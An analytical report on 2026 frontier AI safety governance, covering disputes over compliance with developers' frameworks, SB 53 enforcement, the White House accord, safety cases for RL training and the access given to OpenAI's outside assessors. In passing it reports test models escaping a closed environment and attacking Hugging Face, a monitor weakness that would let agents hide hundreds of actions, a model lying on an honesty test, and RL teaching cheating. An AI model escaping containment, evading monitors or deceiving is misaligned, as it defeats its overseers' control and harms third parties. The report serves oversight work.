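Google released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode on 12 February 2026. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later said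 that it had run further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch.

A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. That is possible but unproven, because giving an existing model more time to reason can also raise its score. The complaint doesn't depend on this inference, because the quoted clause concerns performance rather than the name of the underlying model, and a score that more than doubles looks like a material increase.

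Google may have kept its promise if it ran the further evaluations before the launch, since the clause called for evaluations, not their publication. A duty to publish would have to come from SB 53's rule on transparency reports, so the stronger legal question is whether the new Deep Think counted as substantially modified under that rule. Version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April, makes the framework complaint harder to bring, because a material increase in performance no longer triggers full testing by itself. There is no public evidence that the Deep Think dispute prompted the change.

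The xAI dispute dates from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, but it shows how a numerical limit works in practice. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding. Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control may be greater with models that act on a user's behalf, which is a fair point about a model that writes and runs software.

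xAI's exact limit left little doubt about the result, so the company could dispute only the scope of the rule. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. That complied, though it was hardly reassuring, and a narrow pass can mean that a developer trained the model until it fell just under the line. An exact threshold makes a breach easier to prove without making the threshold a good one.

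Gallagher's complaint about Anthropic instead concerns the dropped pause pledge and the separate compliance framework. The published texts confirm both, but they don't by themselves show that Anthropic broke a rule.

### Companies judging their own compliance

In each dispute over a release, the company with the most to lose from a delay interpreted and applied the rule. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had judged unreasonably under that pressure. His account doesn't show that OpenAI or Google did either, but it explains why a sincere internal finding may not persuade outsiders.

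Precise drafting reduces this problem but does not remove it. A comma could have made clear which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex needed, but determining whether the model had long-range autonomy would have required someone other than the developer to examine the test results before the launch. Gallagher points to financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting standards and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board. An equivalent body for AI could have ruled on OpenAI's clause in January, when a ruling might still have affected the release.

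### Who can bring a claim

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The Midas Project found a plausible violation within days, but it could only publish its argument and hope that he acted. Watchdogs read the texts closely but have no power to demand evidence. The attorney general can subpoena it, but he has other cases to pursue.

| Who | What they can rely on | Main obstacle |
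|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | SB 53, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | The developer holds most of the evidence |
| Other states' attorneys general | Their own consumer protection and privacy laws | They must connect the conduct to their state or its residents |
| A company that a model attacks | Negligence, or laws against computer intrusion | It must prove its own losses |
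| A watchdog group | No claim for penalties under SB 53 | It can complain but cannot demand documents |

Other states acted before California sued. On 3 August a coalition of fifteen states, led by Iowa, demanded that OpenAI explain the attack, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials in states without a frontier AI statute can use those laws to investigate a developer's safety claims, but they can't enforce a framework promise simply because the developer published it.

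If California's suit survives an early motion to dismiss, the state will be able to demand internal documents and question witnesses under oath. That could reveal when OpenAI's staff first saw signs of an escape, which policies applied to the tests, and whether anyone concluded in July that the models were Critical. A settlement could keep this information from becoming public.

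## Autumn 2026: outside assessors, board committees and safety cases

The July attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing, so a committee that only reviews releases would have had little chance to stop it. In the autumn, leading developers endorsed checks that begin during training. They also agreed to let outsiders examine some of those checks, but kept considerable control over what the outsiders could see.

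### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sundar Pichai joins Trump, Zuckerberg, Musk* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of NVIDIA and Elon Musk of xAI. The table applies the accord's four layers to Heron, the invented model from earlier sections.

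| Layer | What the company agrees to do | What Heron's developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Track its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment | Run the practice intrusions and monitor Heron's sessions |
| Internal oversight team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Confirm that the monitor is running and find out why it missed two attacks |
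| Outside auditor or evaluator | Let an independent outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Have outsiders attack the safeguards and inspect the monitoring records |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the process and receive the internal and outside reports | Read both reports and make managers fix the monitor |

The second layer addresses a failure in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring wasn't running on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Someone had to check whether the monitor was running, since testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

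The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" and its measures could eventually become law. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories also agreed to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. There is no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards, and until they agree, each company can largely decide who checks it and how.

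The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose which to hire. An evaluator typically tests models and safeguards, while an auditor typically checks whether a company did what it said it would. A company could hire only evaluators and argue that it had kept its promise, even if no outsider had checked whether it followed its own framework.

OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside assessors and says they support its commitments under the accord. Pichai described the accord as a platform for industry cooperation on safety standards. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that, at about the time of the signing, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

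OpenAI already had a board committee that could halt a release. Google's published framework doesn't identify a board committee for AI risk. Its AGI Futures Council includes Alphabet directors but also senior managers, so it would not by itself be an independent committee of the board. Alphabet could give the task to an existing committee of directors, but it would need to tell outsiders which one.

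### Safety cases before training continues

The day before the signing, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI said that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, which can also teach it to cheat.

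Safety cases traditionally support a decision to put a system into use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines them this way, and Google's framework mainly uses them for this purpose.

A safety case for training is harder to write because the model changes while the case is in force. Suppose Heron's developer argues at the start of a month-long run that Heron is too weak to break out of its test environment. By the third week that may be false, since the run is meant to make Heron more capable. The developer would need to show that the environment could hold a stronger model, or specify how much improvement would require a new review.

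OpenAI proposed that several senior managers review each safety case for a training run and that any of them could veto the run, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The reviewers would include a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would also be accountable for its safety case and the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

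An individual veto offers more protection than a majority vote, because one worried reviewer can stop the run. The automatic pause is also well designed, since the run stops even if a manager ignores the alert. But all the reviewers work for the company, and they include the research managers who want the run to succeed. OpenAI could reduce this conflict of interest by sending every safety case and every veto to the board's Safety and Security Committee. Directors would then notice if a reviewer who often vetoed runs lost the job.

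The other guidelines cover better isolation of test environments, live monitoring and tamper-proof records. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to internal or external deployment.

OpenAI worded the guidelines as recommendations that it expects to change. It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was honest about the science there, but the veto and the automatic pause don't depend on new science, so it could firmly promise those now. According to IT之家, OpenAI has begun putting the recommendations into practice. Mowshowitz wasn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thought that implementing them fully would be a large improvement.

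### Safeguards at each stage, and a framework still being rewritten

OpenAI gave a broader account on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. During research, OpenAI contains the model in isolated test environments. During internal deployment, it tests the model's alignment and watches its behaviour closely. For external deployment, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment at scale.

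Heron's developer had not yet installed a monitor when it let its engineers write code with the model. Under OpenAI's scheme, the developer would have tested Heron's alignment and watched its behaviour closely during that internal use.

This account describes how OpenAI manages risk, but it is not the new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. Much of the text dated from 2023, despite the April 2025 revision. OpenAI said it was strengthening its monitoring and adding alignment and security safeguards earlier in development. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed, according to Constantin, and is mandatory for OpenAI's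 most capable reinforcement learning runs.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI used its existing framework to classify Astra as Critical. Four weeks later it said it was working on a new framework to codify its guidelines for training. It does not appear to have published that framework by early December. Until it does, outsiders can't tell which of these practices OpenAI will make binding on itself, or whether it will keep the instruction to halt development at the Critical level.

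OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "research categories". These areas might pose severe risks but did not yet meet the company's criteria for tracked categories, such as cybersecurity, which have fixed thresholds. The July attack involved both, since agents broke out of a closed environment and then worked independently for days. A rewrite could give long-range autonomy its own threshold and explain what to do when tests are inconclusive, which could also settle the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no public evidence of whether OpenAI plans these changes.

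### OpenAI's four assessors

In September, Anthropic pledged to admit independent embedded evaluators, who have continuing access to a developer's internal models, data and staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

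- **Apollo Research** will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests missed. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on agreeing its scope.
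- **Transluce** will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Both sides intend to follow this with about eight weeks of work in early 2027, covering how test results affect release decisions.
- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to make safety improvements.

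OpenAI provides Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for their tests, but press accounts of the programme don't mention any fees. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Apollo's agreement is the clearest on what assessors may learn and publish. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can interview and can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

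Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish information it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

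Suppose Heron's developer had agreed to the same terms, and an engineer told the assessors that the team had switched off Heron's monitor for a weekend to speed up a training run. If the assessors found this in the logs, they could report it, subject to redactions. If the company withheld the logs and refused to confirm the story, they could report only the refusal and how it limited their conclusions, so readers would not learn that the monitor had been off.

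Even so, Apollo's terms are better than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

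### The dispute over "employee-like access"

Critics compare the November agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said interviews help outsiders find their blind spots.

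Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said that it was retreating from the promise. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for outside evaluators investigating the July attack, called Altman's statement "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalled assessors negotiating over small improvements in access that he thought Altman had already promised. The three have first-hand knowledge, but they are also in a dispute with their former employer. OpenAI dismissed them ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. Mowshowitz worries that the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

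OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list, and that they have a process for getting statements from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, said the assessors would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

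The agreements fall short of the standard Altman himself had set, though the lack of an industry standard is a fair reason to start with a pilot. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment was narrower than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

Companies also fear that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a rival. That justifies supervised devices and confidentiality agreements, but it is a weaker reason to limit which employees an assessor can interview, since the company can require assessors to keep secrets they learn from any employee. Nathan Calvin of Encode considered OpenAI's agreements reasonable collaborations if the company treated them as a first step.

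Mowshowitz objects that none of the four assignments primarily checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This objection matters most for frameworks, because an assessor can discover that a model tried to deceive its developer without finding out whether the committee that should have reviewed the model met.

### What would make an assessor independent

An assessor's independence depends largely on four powers. Heron's developer could undermine an assessment by withholding any of them.

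The assessor first needs to choose its own questions. If the developer asks only whether Heron refuses dangerous requests, the assessor may never learn that engineers were using an unrestricted version. The assessor also needs to see the evidence, including records the developer did not select. It needs to be able to publish its conclusions without the developer's approval, or the public may see only the favourable ones. It also needs to report directly to the board, because a critical report may otherwise go to the managers it criticises.

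The table compares the programmes on the first three powers. It includes METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise involving several companies.

| Programme | Choosing the questions | Seeing the evidence | Publishing without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI | Works on four agreed claims | Selected material and staff | OpenAI can redact; Apollo can explain the effect |
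| METR at OpenAI | Sets its own priorities within one training run | Model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Limited to OpenAI's alignment tests | Pre-approved models, documents and researchers | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Focuses on monitoring and improving training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Will publish some findings; OpenAI redacts confidential information |
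| METR and Redwood pilot | Focused on OpenAI's monitoring system | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary, with undisclosed redactions |
| METR's multi-company report | Covered each company as a whole, not a single model | Most capable internal models, with their raw reasoning | Companies approved the release of non-public information |

Reporting to the board is the simplest of the four because every signatory of the accord has already agreed to it. A board committee is supposed to receive the outside assessors' reports. For this to be useful, the company should send the committee the full, unredacted reports and let the assessors meet directors without managers present.

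Anthropic promised the most access when it pledged in September to give its evaluators employee-level access. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management, also has some control over who examines the company, because it has the power to approve outside reviewers of Risk Reports. But OpenAI made a similar promise about access and then agreed to much narrower terms, so the terms of Anthropic's agreements matter more than its pledge.

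When Google signed the accord, it agreed to an outside auditor or evaluator and a board committee, but version 3.1 of its framework, published five months earlier, requires neither. Google has the power to name its assessor and the board committee that receives the reports in the next version, and to set a date for publication.

The Frontier Model Forum leaves developers plenty of discretion, writing that they "may engage" outside assessors when useful and to whatever depth is useful. It also describes a "confirmatory" assessment, in which an outsider examines how a developer ran its own tests and whether its conclusions have enough support. Transluce's work comes closest to this. In a full version, the assessor would follow one model from its first tests to its release and check each step against the framework.

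Giving assessors complete freedom to publish would be unwise, because attackers could use a report to learn how to evade a monitor. It would be better to let the company redact only for listed reasons, such as security and trade secrets, and let the assessor say how much the company removed and why the removed material mattered. The board would receive the full report, and a regulator could too. SB 53 already requires developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents it covers, so this arrangement would extend an existing practice.

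### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Before building a model beyond each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The first limit would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

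OpenAI cited its September pause in training and testing its most capable models, which set it back against competitors, and argued that common standards would let a company be careful without losing ground to its rivals. This argument addresses the collective-action problem that Google described in its framework. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, but said the decision was unrelated to any safety incidents. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek site InfoCom, notes that OpenAI left open how its proposed limits would be enforced and what role governments would have.

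OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its models' results but calculated them on internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. An embedded assessor could run the same test on every company's models, but only if all the companies granted access before training went past the limit.
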